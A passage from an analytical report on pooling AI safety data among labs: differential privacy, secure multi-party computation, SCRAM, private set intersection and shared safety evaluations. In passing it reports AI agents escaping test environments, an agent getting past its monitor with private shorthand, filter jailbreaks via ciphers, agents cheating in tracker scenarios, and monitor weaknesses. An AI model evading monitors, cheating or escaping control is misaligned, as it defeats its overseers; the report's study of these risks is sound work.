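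Suppose the body publishes a figure for each of three incident categories every quarter, or 12 figures a year, each at ε = 1. If the protected unit is one incident, the year's privacy loss is ε = 1, because each incident falls into one category and one quarter. But a lab can contribute to all 12 figures, so if the protected unit is a lab, the year's loss is ε = 12. A rival that began the year 50% sure of a claim about a lab's whole record could then end it more than 99.999% sure.

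To keep the lab's loss at 1 for the year, the body would have to limit each figure to one-twelfth of that loss, which requires 12 times as much noise. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares ε to a fiscal budget that the publisher divides among its figures until it runs out. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that each group of figures must get only a very small share to keep the overall loss within bounds.

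With Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, the labs can release more figures on the same privacy budget. Webb and colleagues calculate that Laplace noise is better for a single figure, but Gaussian noise needs less variance when there are more. Under their accounting, 12 figures need about 3.5 times as much noise as one (the square root of 12), instead of 12 times as much. A total that is already unusable with the noise for one release would still be unusable.

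The body also has to count a figure restated with fresh noise as a new release. If it published the total of 80 a hundred times, adding new noise of scale 50 each time, readers could average the results and get within about six of the true total. It should draw the noise once and reprint the same noisy total.

### The settings for the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau spent nearly two years choosing ε for the 2020 census and raised it repeatedly. Its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) set ε at 6.0 for an early set of test data, with 4.0 for people and 2.0 for housing. By April 2021, after more than 600 trial runs, ε was 12.2, according to the bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for people and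 2.47 for housing.

Data users had complained about errors in the figures for tribal areas, small towns, and race and ethnicity, so the bureau used most of the increase for population, race and ethnicity counts in areas larger than a block. It refused requests for nearly perfect figures for single blocks because that accuracy would have made the protection unworkable.

Taken literally, ε = 17.14 is a very loose limit, since it lets one person's record make a result up to 28 million times more likely. But it covers every table about people in the release, so each table uses only a share of it, and one person changes any count by at most one. The published ε was converted from a related measure, ρ (rho). *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains that the bureau used ρ to track its privacy losses and added a whole-number version of Gaussian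 noise. Outside researchers were still unsure how much protection this gave, and *Census TopDown* described the system's overall guarantees as poorly understood.

The bureau could publish its settings and the code that added the noise, whereas it had kept its earlier method of swapping households secret. This openness would appeal to labs. A neutral body that added noise could write the cap, ε and the formula into the contract, instead of having to hide p from its own members as it does under the p-percent rule.

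The Census Bureau may no longer use this method, because on 4 June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, banned noise in all statistics from the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the order took effect immediately, with no public comment. The order's text, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, makes coarser figures the preferred protection and allows suppression only as a last resort. The department justifies the ban on grounds of accuracy.

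Critics say the agencies will have to publish less. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes data expert Beth Jarosz, who fears for figures on neighbourhoods and rural communities. APDU, an association of people who use public data, blames the order for an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). The ban also covers business figures. A post on Scott Aaronson's blog points out that the Quarterly Workforce Indicators have relied on noise since 2002.

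A private neutral body or a California agency could still add noise. But under the order, any use of noise is inconsistent with the Commerce Department's policies, so a pool run by another part of the department might have trouble getting approval.

### Methods for data that a few companies dominate

Business data have the same problem as the labs' data on a larger scale, because one hospital or factory can supply most of the jobs in a county. When Webb and colleagues gave every business in two synthetic state datasets the same full protection, the noise left the data "fairly useless". Statisticians have proposed several ways to protect large companies less, but each has drawbacks.

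Seeman and colleagues propose per-record differential privacy, in which the privacy loss depends on the size of the contributor. Their method splits a large record into pieces of limited size and adds only enough noise to hide one piece. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss, measured by ρ, grows with the square of the number of pieces. Suppose the body splits the labs' escapes into pieces of up to ten. Labs C, D and E need one piece each, B needs three and A needs four, so B's loss is nine times the loss for one piece and A's is 16 times. If ρ for one piece is 1, the total of 80 is off by about 6 on average.

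The body can publish the rule that links size to loss, but not the loss for any one lab. If it announced that a lab's loss was 16, readers would know the lab had between 31 and 40 escapes.

In simulated data with extreme outliers, Seeman and colleagues got a median error of 10%, and fewer than 1% of records had a privacy loss above the baseline of 1. On synthetic County Business Patterns data, splitting produced far smaller errors than caps. But they tested only groups of at least 100 business sites. With five labs, the two that lose protection are 40% of the contributors and account for 81% of the escapes.

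The privacy loss can also become very large. In an example from Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024), in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*, a site with 10,000 employees splits into 1,000 pieces, so its loss is a million times that of a shop with five employees. They designed noise that makes the loss grow much more slowly as contributors get bigger. The loss grows with the square root of a contributor's influence in one version and roughly with the logarithm in another.

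Finley and colleagues tested these methods on 323,402 simulated business records and on a federal cattle survey. Adding their noise directly to totals gave the largest businesses much smaller privacy losses than Gaussian noise did, with similar errors. A second approach, which adds the noise to the logarithm of the total, produced errors above 10% for at least three-quarters of the business totals in every size group. The researchers tuned the noise using medians from the raw data, which a real publisher couldn't do without weakening the privacy guarantee, so the results show what well-chosen settings might achieve.

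Labs would gain almost nothing from noise that fades slowly. The table compares Laplace noise with the square-root version, both set so that the total of 80 is off by 6 on average.

| Lab | Escapes | Loss with Laplace noise (ε) | Loss with square-root noise (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 25 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| C | 8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| D | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| E | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Lab A does slightly better and every other lab does worse. The method is worth using when the largest contributor is thousands of times bigger than the typical one, as in the business records, where the median site had two employees and the largest had 19,589. For a contributor with 4,000 escapes, the same noise would reduce the loss from 667 to 63.

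Webb and colleagues object to giving large businesses strictly weaker guarantees because they think officials would struggle to defend them. A pool would have the same trouble persuading Lab A, whose data it needs most. Webb and colleagues would give every business equally strong protection, but over a range that depends on its size. Two values fall in the same range if their square roots differ by no more than a set distance, which they put at 0.5 for employment. At that distance, the range is 34 to 46 for Lab A's 40 escapes and 1 to 3 for Lab E's 2.

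Adding noise leaves the total usable. At a moderate setting, a single release of the total of 80 would be off by about 7 on average. In a trial on confidential employment records from one US state, the noisy figures for all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the true ones. But the noise would hide only small differences, such as whether A had 34 escapes or 40, and a rival could still learn that A had far more than 10. Even for small differences, the protection in the trial was modest, since a rival choosing between two equally likely values could be right up to 87% of the time.

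The amount of noise also depends on the total itself, so the body couldn't publish that amount exactly. Webb and colleagues offer a second method that fixes this problem for most figures, but it works best in groups that no single business dominates.

### Where noise does help

Noise works well when the sensitive information is about a single event or person. A company that Lab A's agent broke into may worry that readers will spot its case in the total. Protecting one incident at ε = 1 addresses that worry and adds an average error of 1 to the total. This error matters less as the count grows, and it would be negligible if the five labs together had blocked 300,000 attempts to get help with biological weapons.

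Differential privacy can also protect the users in a lab's own data. Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reports have to respect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the records behind them can include users' messages. Suppose Lab C's filter stopped 12,000 conversations last quarter, and the lab counts no more than 20 from any one user. Noise with a scale of 20 hides whether any particular person was among them, and changes the total by less than 0.2% on average. Lab C can add the noise before sending the figure, so that even the neutral body never learns the exact count. Rivals can still tell from the figure roughly how many conversations the filter stopped.

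Having each lab add noise to its own count works badly for hiding the labs themselves. If each of the five labs added noise with a scale of 50, the total would be off by about 123 on average, compared with 50 if the noise were added once to the total. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the census avoided this larger error with a trusted curator, a single body that holds the raw data and adds the noise once. Encrypted computation can achieve the smaller error without a curator.

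Differential privacy works better for pools with many smaller contributors. Suppose 400 banks, hospitals and software firms report escapes by the agents they have bought, each company's count is capped at five, and the total is 600. At ε = 1, noise with a scale of 5 would hide any one company's count and change the total by less than 1% on average. SAFE could publish such a figure if it left out the frontier labs, because a lab with 40 escapes would count as five and the total would miss most of what had happened.

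### Whether a large ε is better than none

Defenders of noise could argue that labs don't need ε = 1, since the census used a far higher value, and that some noise must protect a lab better than an exact figure does. The table tests this argument on the total of 80, with whole labs as the protected unit and a cap of 50. The last two columns show how confident a rival could become if it started at 50%.

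| ε | Average error in the total | That A had 50 escapes, not 0 | That A had 40 escapes, not 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | 17 | 95% | 65% |
| 5 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | Nearly 100% | 88% |
| 20 | 2.5 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The reply is partly right. At ε = 5, readers learn that there were 80 escapes, give or take 10. A rival that knew every other lab's count could estimate Lab A's only to within about 10, whereas with the exact total it could calculate A's count. The noise would also weaken the subtraction attacks. If the body added separate noise to the total of 80 for all members and the total of 78 without Lab E before publishing them, nobody could recover E's count of 2 by subtracting one from the other.

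At that setting, the body would still struggle to detect a change from one year to the next. The difference between two such totals is off by 15 on average, and noise alone would produce an apparent rise or fall of 30 or more about one time in eight. The protection also weakens as the body publishes more. Publishing three categories a quarter at ε = 5 would bring a lab's privacy loss to 60 for the year, and a lab whose record hardly changed from quarter to quarter would be easy to pick out.

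The stated value of ε can also mislead. A pool that advertised ε = 1 for single incidents would seem far stricter than the census, but Lab A's privacy loss would be 40. Before accepting any value of ε, a lab's lawyers should ask what the protected unit is, what the cap is and how many figures the body will publish.

For one total a year, adding noise at about ε = 5 would be worthwhile, and it would protect Lab A better than rounding to the nearest ten. It wouldn't work for the seven attempted weight thefts. With a cap of 10 and the same ε, the published figure would be off by only 2 on average, but a rival that knew the other labs' counts and thought Lab B equally likely to have had six attempts or none could become 95% sure that it had had six.

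## Computing totals that no one can trace to a lab's input

A neutral body that adds noise to a total still has to see every lab's exact count first. Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods, removes that step by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The parties can also agree that only some of them will see the result, according to *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

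### Adding five hidden counts

Suppose the labs had 40, 25, 8, 5 and 2 escapes and want the total. They agree to do the arithmetic modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits of any sum. Lab A draws four random numbers between 0 and 999, then picks a fifth so that all five add up to 40. (In the table they add up to 2,040, which becomes 40.) These five numbers are A's shares. A keeps one and sends one to each rival over a private channel, and the other labs do the same.

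| Lab and count | Share A holds | Share B holds | Share C holds | Share D holds | Share E holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 | 412 | 745 | 97 | 530 | 256 |
| B: 25 | 671 | 204 | 938 | 15 | 197 |
| C: 8 | 450 | 388 | 726 | 161 | 283 |
| D: 5 | 89 | 907 | 342 | 618 | 49 |
| E: 2 | 533 | 176 | 864 | 295 | 134 |
| Subtotal | 155 | 420 | 967 | 619 | 919 |

Each lab adds up its own column and announces the subtotal. The five subtotals add up to 3,080, so the answer is 80. Lab B has seen one number from Lab A, 745, and would have been just as likely to receive that number if there had been no escapes at Lab A.

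Three labs can't work out another lab's count by colluding. If B, C and D pool everything they hold, they still lack the share that A kept and the one it sent to E. They can subtract their own counts from 80 to find that A and E had 42 between them, but every way of splitting the 42 fits their numbers equally well. If E joins them, the four can subtract the 1,743 they sent A from its subtotal of 155, recover the missing share of 412, and work out A's count of 40. They could get the same answer more simply by subtracting their own four counts from 80.

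Hackers also have less to steal when no central store holds the counts. In the earlier example, a hacker had about a 4% chance a year of getting Lab C's report from either the lab or a neutral body. If a count leaves Lab C only as random shares, that chance falls to roughly 2%, the chance of a theft from the lab itself.

The method takes little computation. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a similar one for banks, after a financial crisis in which regulators had known too little about the exposures of firms such as AIG and Lehman Brothers. Each pair of banks swaps random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result. When the published results are added up, every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, leaving the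 sum of the secret figures. The paper demonstrates this with public data on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, and reports that the method would run extremely fast even with several thousand participants.

Their proof assumes everyone follows the rules. In the labs' version, Lab E could wait until it had seen the other four subtotals, work out the true total of 80, and then announce 949 instead of 919. The other four labs would then get a total of 110. Abbe and colleagues say extensions can deal with cheating, but they don't describe those extensions.

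### The answer is still 80

Cryptography hides each lab's input from the holder and the other members, but the total reveals just as much as it would if a neutral body had added up the counts on paper. Lab B can still subtract its own 25 from the total and learn that Lab A had at most 55.

Abbe and colleagues say that nobody can reverse-engineer their measures to learn about an individual bank. That holds for the messages the banks exchange, but the example has only three banks, so each one can subtract its own loans from the total and learn what the other two hold between them.

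More complex statistics can disclose much more. Abbe and colleagues point out that a concentration index, which adds up the squares of each participant's share of the total, takes only two secure sums. Labs might want one to see whether a few of them account for most of the escapes. For the five labs it is 2,318/6,400, or about 0.36. If they released the exact value alongside the total of 80, Lab B could work out that its rivals' counts were either 40, 8, 5 and 2 or 37, 18, 0 and 0, even though every message had stayed perfectly secret.

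A pool that uses encryption needs the same reconstruction test before each release as one that uses a trusted holder. The labs could also add noise inside the computation so that nobody sees the exact total.

### SCRAM, the closest precedent

Researchers at MIT have already done something like this with large companies' records of cyberattacks. Their platform is called SCRAM, for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. In the pilot that de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) describe in *SCRAM*, six large companies computed adoption rates for 171 security measures and linked the losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. (MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* counts seven companies, with 50,000 employees each on average, and 50 incidents.)

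The companies' worries were much like the labs'. They feared that reporting an attack would damage their reputation and show competitors how they defended themselves. They had also refused to send such data to a trusted third party, because the third party could be hacked or could leak the data by accident.

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while they stay encrypted. Each company encrypted its answers and its list of losses over two years, and a central server added up the figures without being able to read them. The result was also encrypted. Decrypting anything required a key from every participant, as Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains, so each company protected itself by agreeing to decrypt only the result. This arrangement would appeal to a nervous lab, but it would also let any one of five labs block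 publication.

The results showed that three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malicious software, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (network entry points that should be shut), and neglecting the logs that record what happens on a system. Every company had said that it blocked unauthorised ports. A company with one such loss might have blamed bad luck, but the pooled losses showed that a defence they all believed in was failing across the group. AI labs had a similar problem in 2026, when several wrongly believed that their test environments had no internet access.

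*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes SCRAM as a relatively simple prototype, while accepting that it proved the idea feasible. Staff had to enter data by hand on terminals cut off from any network, and the system could only count and add.

Recruiting companies was harder than the cryptography. Many of those the researchers approached wanted to see the first results before contributing their data. If two of the five labs waited, the first total would cover only three, and any two of those could subtract their own counts from it to get the third lab's count.

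### What small groups give away

The finding about ports also revealed each company's answer. Once participants know that 100% of the group claims to use a measure, they know what every member said. If five of six companies use it, the one that doesn't knows that all the others do, and each of the five knows that exactly one of the others doesn't.

A company could often work out the others' answers from the total. Suppose six companies each answer yes or no, and each has a 70% chance of using any given measure, independently of the others. For about 43% of the measures, or 74 out of 171, the number of users would be zero, one, five or six, and at least one company could work out every other company's answer. With five companies, the figure would be 56%.

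Even a larger group may have few incidents to pool if the events are rare. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues (2024) ran SCRAM again with 25 US firms from one industry's information-sharing group. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the firms had only four incidents that cost more than $5,000, at three firms, for a total of $580,000. The platform also counted firms by loss band, with two between $50,000 and $500,000 and one between $5,000 and $50,000.

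The researchers then analyzed their own output as a rival would. They subtracted $50,000 for the small loss and another $50,000 as the least the second firm could have lost, which left at most $480,000 for the firm with the largest loss. They rounded this down to $450,000.

Their appendix allows a tighter limit on one company's worst incident. A firm that reported an incident could blame up to five security measures, and the system split the loss evenly among them. To show which defences matter most, a table lists the total loss assigned to each measure: $325,000 for checking employees' skills, $90,000 for training, $75,000 each for two backup measures, and $15,000 for login security. An incident blamed on a single measure can't have cost more than $325,000. The limit is lower for an incident blamed on several, because each measure's equal share can't exceed that measure's total. So no single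 incident cost more than $325,000, and a loss of $450,000 is possible only if it combines the two incidents at one firm.

Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* (2024), an MIT master's thesis, uses a linear program, the method behind the reconstruction attacks on census tables, to show that SCRAM's outputs reveal sensitive information about individual participants. It then sets two standards for a safe output, differential privacy and protection against "predicate singling out". The second means that an attacker who has seen the output shouldn't be able to write a description that fits exactly one participant more reliably than chance would allow.

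Magrefty finds existing methods inadequate for small datasets and proposes two new ones. The first turns a number into yes-or-no questions, such as "did you have at least ten escapes?", and has each participant answer with some deliberate randomness. With five labs, if each gives the true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise, the estimate of how many labs' true answer is yes is typically off by about two.

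The second method groups similar values and reports a summary of each group. Labs A and B would form one group, averaging 32.5 escapes, and C, D and E would form another, averaging 5. Lab B could then double 32.5 and subtract its own 25 to get A's 40. Exact averages are therefore safe only in larger groups, and five labs are too few to form them. The thesis argues that the two techniques balance privacy and usefulness. That may well be right for SCRAM's later, larger groups, but neither technique would help much with a table of five labs.

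### Faster computations on more data

Sums are easy to compute because each party can add up its shares alone. Comparing two hidden numbers, to find the larger or see if they match, takes many multiplications, and each one requires every computer involved to message all the others. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009) cut the number of multiplications needed to check whether two hidden internet addresses match from 2,592 to 34. The software let networks monitor attacks and faults together. One task that took general-purpose software two days took SEPIA three minutes. In tests with up to 140 contributing networks, it processed each five-minute batch of traffic data within five minutes.

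The 140 networks sent shares of their data to nine computers, which did the computing and could belong to some of the networks or to outsiders. SEPIA hides each number with a random curve, whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each computer one point on it. Any five points are enough to recover the curve, and four reveal nothing. This lets the work continue if some computers fail, but it also means fewer conspirators are needed to uncover a secret number. If the five labs ran such a system on their own machines, any three of them could recover the other two labs' exact counts. In the secure sum, the same three labs learn only the other two's total, 42.

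SEPIA's most useful feature for a safety pool is a protocol that reveals a security alert only if enough members have reported it. The labs could apply the threshold rule in the same way, so the total of seven attempted weight thefts, which came from only two labs, would stay hidden even from the people enforcing the rule. An optional check can also confirm that no member's number exceeds an agreed maximum, without revealing the number.

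Cryptographers had studied these methods for more than two decades before a sugar-beet auction in Denmark put one to practical use in January 2008. Reynolds and colleagues list later uses, including linking private datasets in Estonia, estimating the gender wage gap from private pay data, and matching banks' buy and sell orders. For *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, Baral, Reynolds and colleagues collected security data from 83 municipalities. According to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, financial firms also use the technology to protect digital assets by splitting a key among several custodians, who each sign part of a transaction. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) covers joint calculations of banks' potential losses and shared detection of fraud.

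Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues noted in 2022 that the volume of messages usually limited such systems to three or four parties. Their design combines shared keys with homomorphic encryption, and lets organisations train an attack-detection model together without handing over their data. Five labs would exceed the usual limit, but adding up a few counts takes so few messages that the volume wouldn't be a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange and the SAFE draft rely on a contract and a trusted holder instead.

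### Finding the entries that two lists share

Labs also hold lists of jailbreaks and of the email and internet addresses of people who attack their models. Two labs might want to know which entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. Cryptographers call this private set intersection.

If labs scramble their entries with the same public formula and compare the results, a rival can recover entries by guessing. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older, still common kind, so a lab could scramble all of them and look up every address its rival sent.

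A better method has each lab lock the entries with its own secret number. In a toy version, each entry is already a small number. Lab A locks an entry by raising it to the power of 3, its secret, and Lab B by raising it to the power of 5. Both labs keep only the remainder after dividing the result by 47.

| Entry | Whose list | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 28 | 2 |
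| 14 | A | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | B | 3 | 27 |
| 21 | B | 36 | 32 |

The labs swap their locked numbers, and each locks the other's numbers again with its own secret power. Cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result as doing the two steps in the other order, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same number. Both labs see 27 twice and know that they share entry 14. Lab A can't tell that B's other entry was 21. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret power, and the labs learn only the matches and the lengths of the lists.

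Lab A can still defeat it by padding its list with guesses, because every match confirms that a guess was on Lab B's list. If A entered all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, it would recover every address on B's list. B would notice a list that long and could limit its length, but A could still test a few hundred addresses it cares about, such as those of B's customers. A could also use an anonymous account to send a new jailbreak to B's model and then put the same text on its own list. A match would show that B's monitors had caught the jailbreak, and no match would suggest that they had missed it.

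Jailbreaks are harder to guess than addresses because they are long texts. They are also harder to match, since changing one word produces a completely different number, so two labs facing the same trick in different wording would see no overlap. The labs could sort jailbreaks into agreed types and compare those, but there would be so few types that a lab could guess them all.

Private set intersection is useful for attackers' accounts, because two labs that find a shared entry can then discuss it under the Forum's contract. It won't spread new knowledge, because it is designed to hide whatever only one lab has seen, such as a jailbreak known only to Lab C, which is the kind its rivals most need to learn about.

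### What encryption can't repair

Nobody can check an input that stays secret. SEPIA's test for a maximum would catch an absurdly high count, but not a lab that reported 4 escapes instead of 40. Abbe and colleagues argue that secrecy encourages honesty, since a bank gains nothing by lying about a figure that stays private and risks its reputation if someone finds out. This argument is weaker for labs, because a total of 80 could bring new laws on all of them, and Lab A, with half the escapes, has the most to gain from lowering it. Abbe and colleagues also want random inspections and severe penalties. A lab could give an auditor a sealed copy of its input, which the auditor could later open and compare with the lab's logs.

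The 25 firms in the later SCRAM study had expected much larger losses than the group reported. Several suggested this was because firms willing to join were better defended than most. Underreporting would also have produced a low figure, and the researchers had no individual records to check.

Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. In SCRAM's pilot, one firm entered its data in the wrong format. If Lab C typed its 48,000 agent sessions into the box for escapes, the entry would become 0 modulo 1,000 and the total would come out as 72, which looks normal. Checking each entry before encryption, as the later SCRAM study did, prevents some of these errors.

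A secure sum wouldn't help labs that count incidents differently, because it would add their figures together without revealing the inconsistency. Reynolds and colleagues name the lack of standard definitions as a key problem in measuring cyber risk. An analyst reading the reports would notice the mismatch, but no one can compare reports in an encrypted pool, so the labs have to agree on definitions before pooling starts.

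The computation also has to answer the questions it was run for. Reynolds and colleagues wanted to know whether firms with weaker defences had lost more money, but SCRAM couldn't yet link each firm's losses to the strength of its defences. So they assumed that weaker firms had lost more, assigned the largest loss to a firm with defences 30% below average and the smallest to one 15% above, and drew a curve through the points. Firms that use the curve to forecast their own losses rely on that assumption.

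Labs that learned they had 80 escapes in total might next ask how many began with a password in an old log. They would have to agree on the new question, search their records again and run another computation, and the result would give rivals one more figure to combine with the others. A secure sum would not have revealed the private shorthand that got Lab C's agent past its monitor, because nobody would have known to ask about it.

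## Pooling safety evaluations

Safety evaluations give labs information to pool before anything goes wrong, and one tester can apply the same definitions to every lab's models. What rivals learn depends on whether the labs share the test questions, the method for drawing out a model's full abilities, the scores, or access to the model itself.

### What each part gives away

A lab that has the test questions can train its model on them, either on purpose or because they slip into a large training set. This raises the score on most tests, but a lab would like a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train the model to refuse those questions. Suppose a model can solve half of 100 tasks, and its developer has seen 30 of them. Teaching the model to refuse the 30 would cut its score from 50 to 35 and leave it almost as dangerous. Questions about weapons are also hazardous in themselves,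 because they show which steps experts think are hard.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, more tools, extra training or more attempts. It affects scores greatly. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, so labs that allow different numbers of tries can't compare their results. They could agree on one method, but the techniques that help a model pass a hacking test also make it a better coding product, so labs have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

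Benchmark scores can reveal that a lab has a stronger unreleased model. If Lab A's best product scores 52 on a test and A then submits a score of 71, its rivals know that A has something better. Charnock and colleagues still want labs to report their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Rivals could then track each lab's unreleased models through the year. A lab can at least hide a model's name. For example, the redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model only as "Model 2".

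Access to the model reveals the most, because a rival could probe its weaknesses or train a competing model on its answers. Testers often need a version with the safeguards off, since safeguards hide what the model can do. In the UK AISI test that went wrong in July, Claude Mythos 5 ran without its hacking safeguards and was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

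### Labs testing each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings that August. Both companies loosened some safeguards for the other's testers. In OpenAI's test of whether models make up facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

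The exercise leaked little because each company kept its test questions to itself and tested models that anyone could already buy. Testing only released models is also its main limitation as a precedent, since people worry most about models still inside the labs. Labs also tend to test for failures they have already seen in their own models. A rival needs much the same access to test a model for safety as to study it for ideas. Anthropic had meanwhile cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms against using it to build competing products.

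Members of the Frontier Model Forum share test sets of biology and hacking prompts that came out of their information exchange. In its *Progress Update*, the Forum reported no scores from these sets, but said it wanted to share with others in the field material that is too sensitive to publish. Prompts like these help a lab train its safeguards, but once every member has them, they are a poor test of any member's model. The Forum could fix this by giving members half of each set and keeping the other half for testing.

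### Testers outside the labs

Governments can test rival labs' products without gaining a commercial advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found ways to smuggle in instructions, get past the filters with ciphers, and jailbreak a model with one trick that worked across many requests. The labs used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Testers with access to both companies' filters also learn which tricks work on both, which neither company can find out alone.

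Public trackers need no permission because they test models already on sale. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results from 25 scenarios in which agents could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

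A tracker provides a baseline that labs would struggle to get by pooling their own figures, and it reveals nothing about them that a paying customer couldn't discover. The gap between Google's two models also shows that a single figure for each lab would mean little. But a tracker can't test a model before release, and a company that knows the scenarios can train on them. Trackers also weaken the anonymity of pooled data, since they give rivals a good idea of what each lab's released models can do.

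### Evaluators inside the labs

In February 2026 METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, began a pilot that is the closest thing so far to a pooled evaluation of internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, 16 February to 16 March. It assesses the risk that AI agents working inside each company might end up running outside that company's control. METR said that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

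In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and promised outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to see evidence it can't make public, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

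OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | Can the lab stop publication? | Can the lab cut text? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes, but it didn't | Yes, but it didn't |
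| METR's team inside Anthropic | No | Yes, for certain sensitive findings |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, but it can ask for a delay | Yes, for confidential information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions. For a pool of safety evaluations, the right to cut text matters as much as the right to veto conclusions.

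An outsider's request for records can be useful even if the outsider publishes nothing. In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR came across test runs with internet access that the company's July search had missed. They found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

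METR's David Rein also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. A competitor could not have had that access.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the labs to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify an accountant. I would put more weight on the power to withdraw access, because a lab could use it just when a finding was damaging.

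Like any neutral body, an evaluator that works for several labs is also a target for hackers. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information.

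### What redaction costs

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and has let METR read fuller ones. For a review in March, METR saw five passages that the public didn't. The October review shows how much such passages can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

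Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led those who saw them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the public picture rosier as well as less clear. They also deprived other labs of examples of monitor failures, which their engineers would need to check their own monitors.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's own report. Because Anthropic made no cuts to the review, readers learned that the hidden examples supported the opposite conclusion, but not what those examples were.

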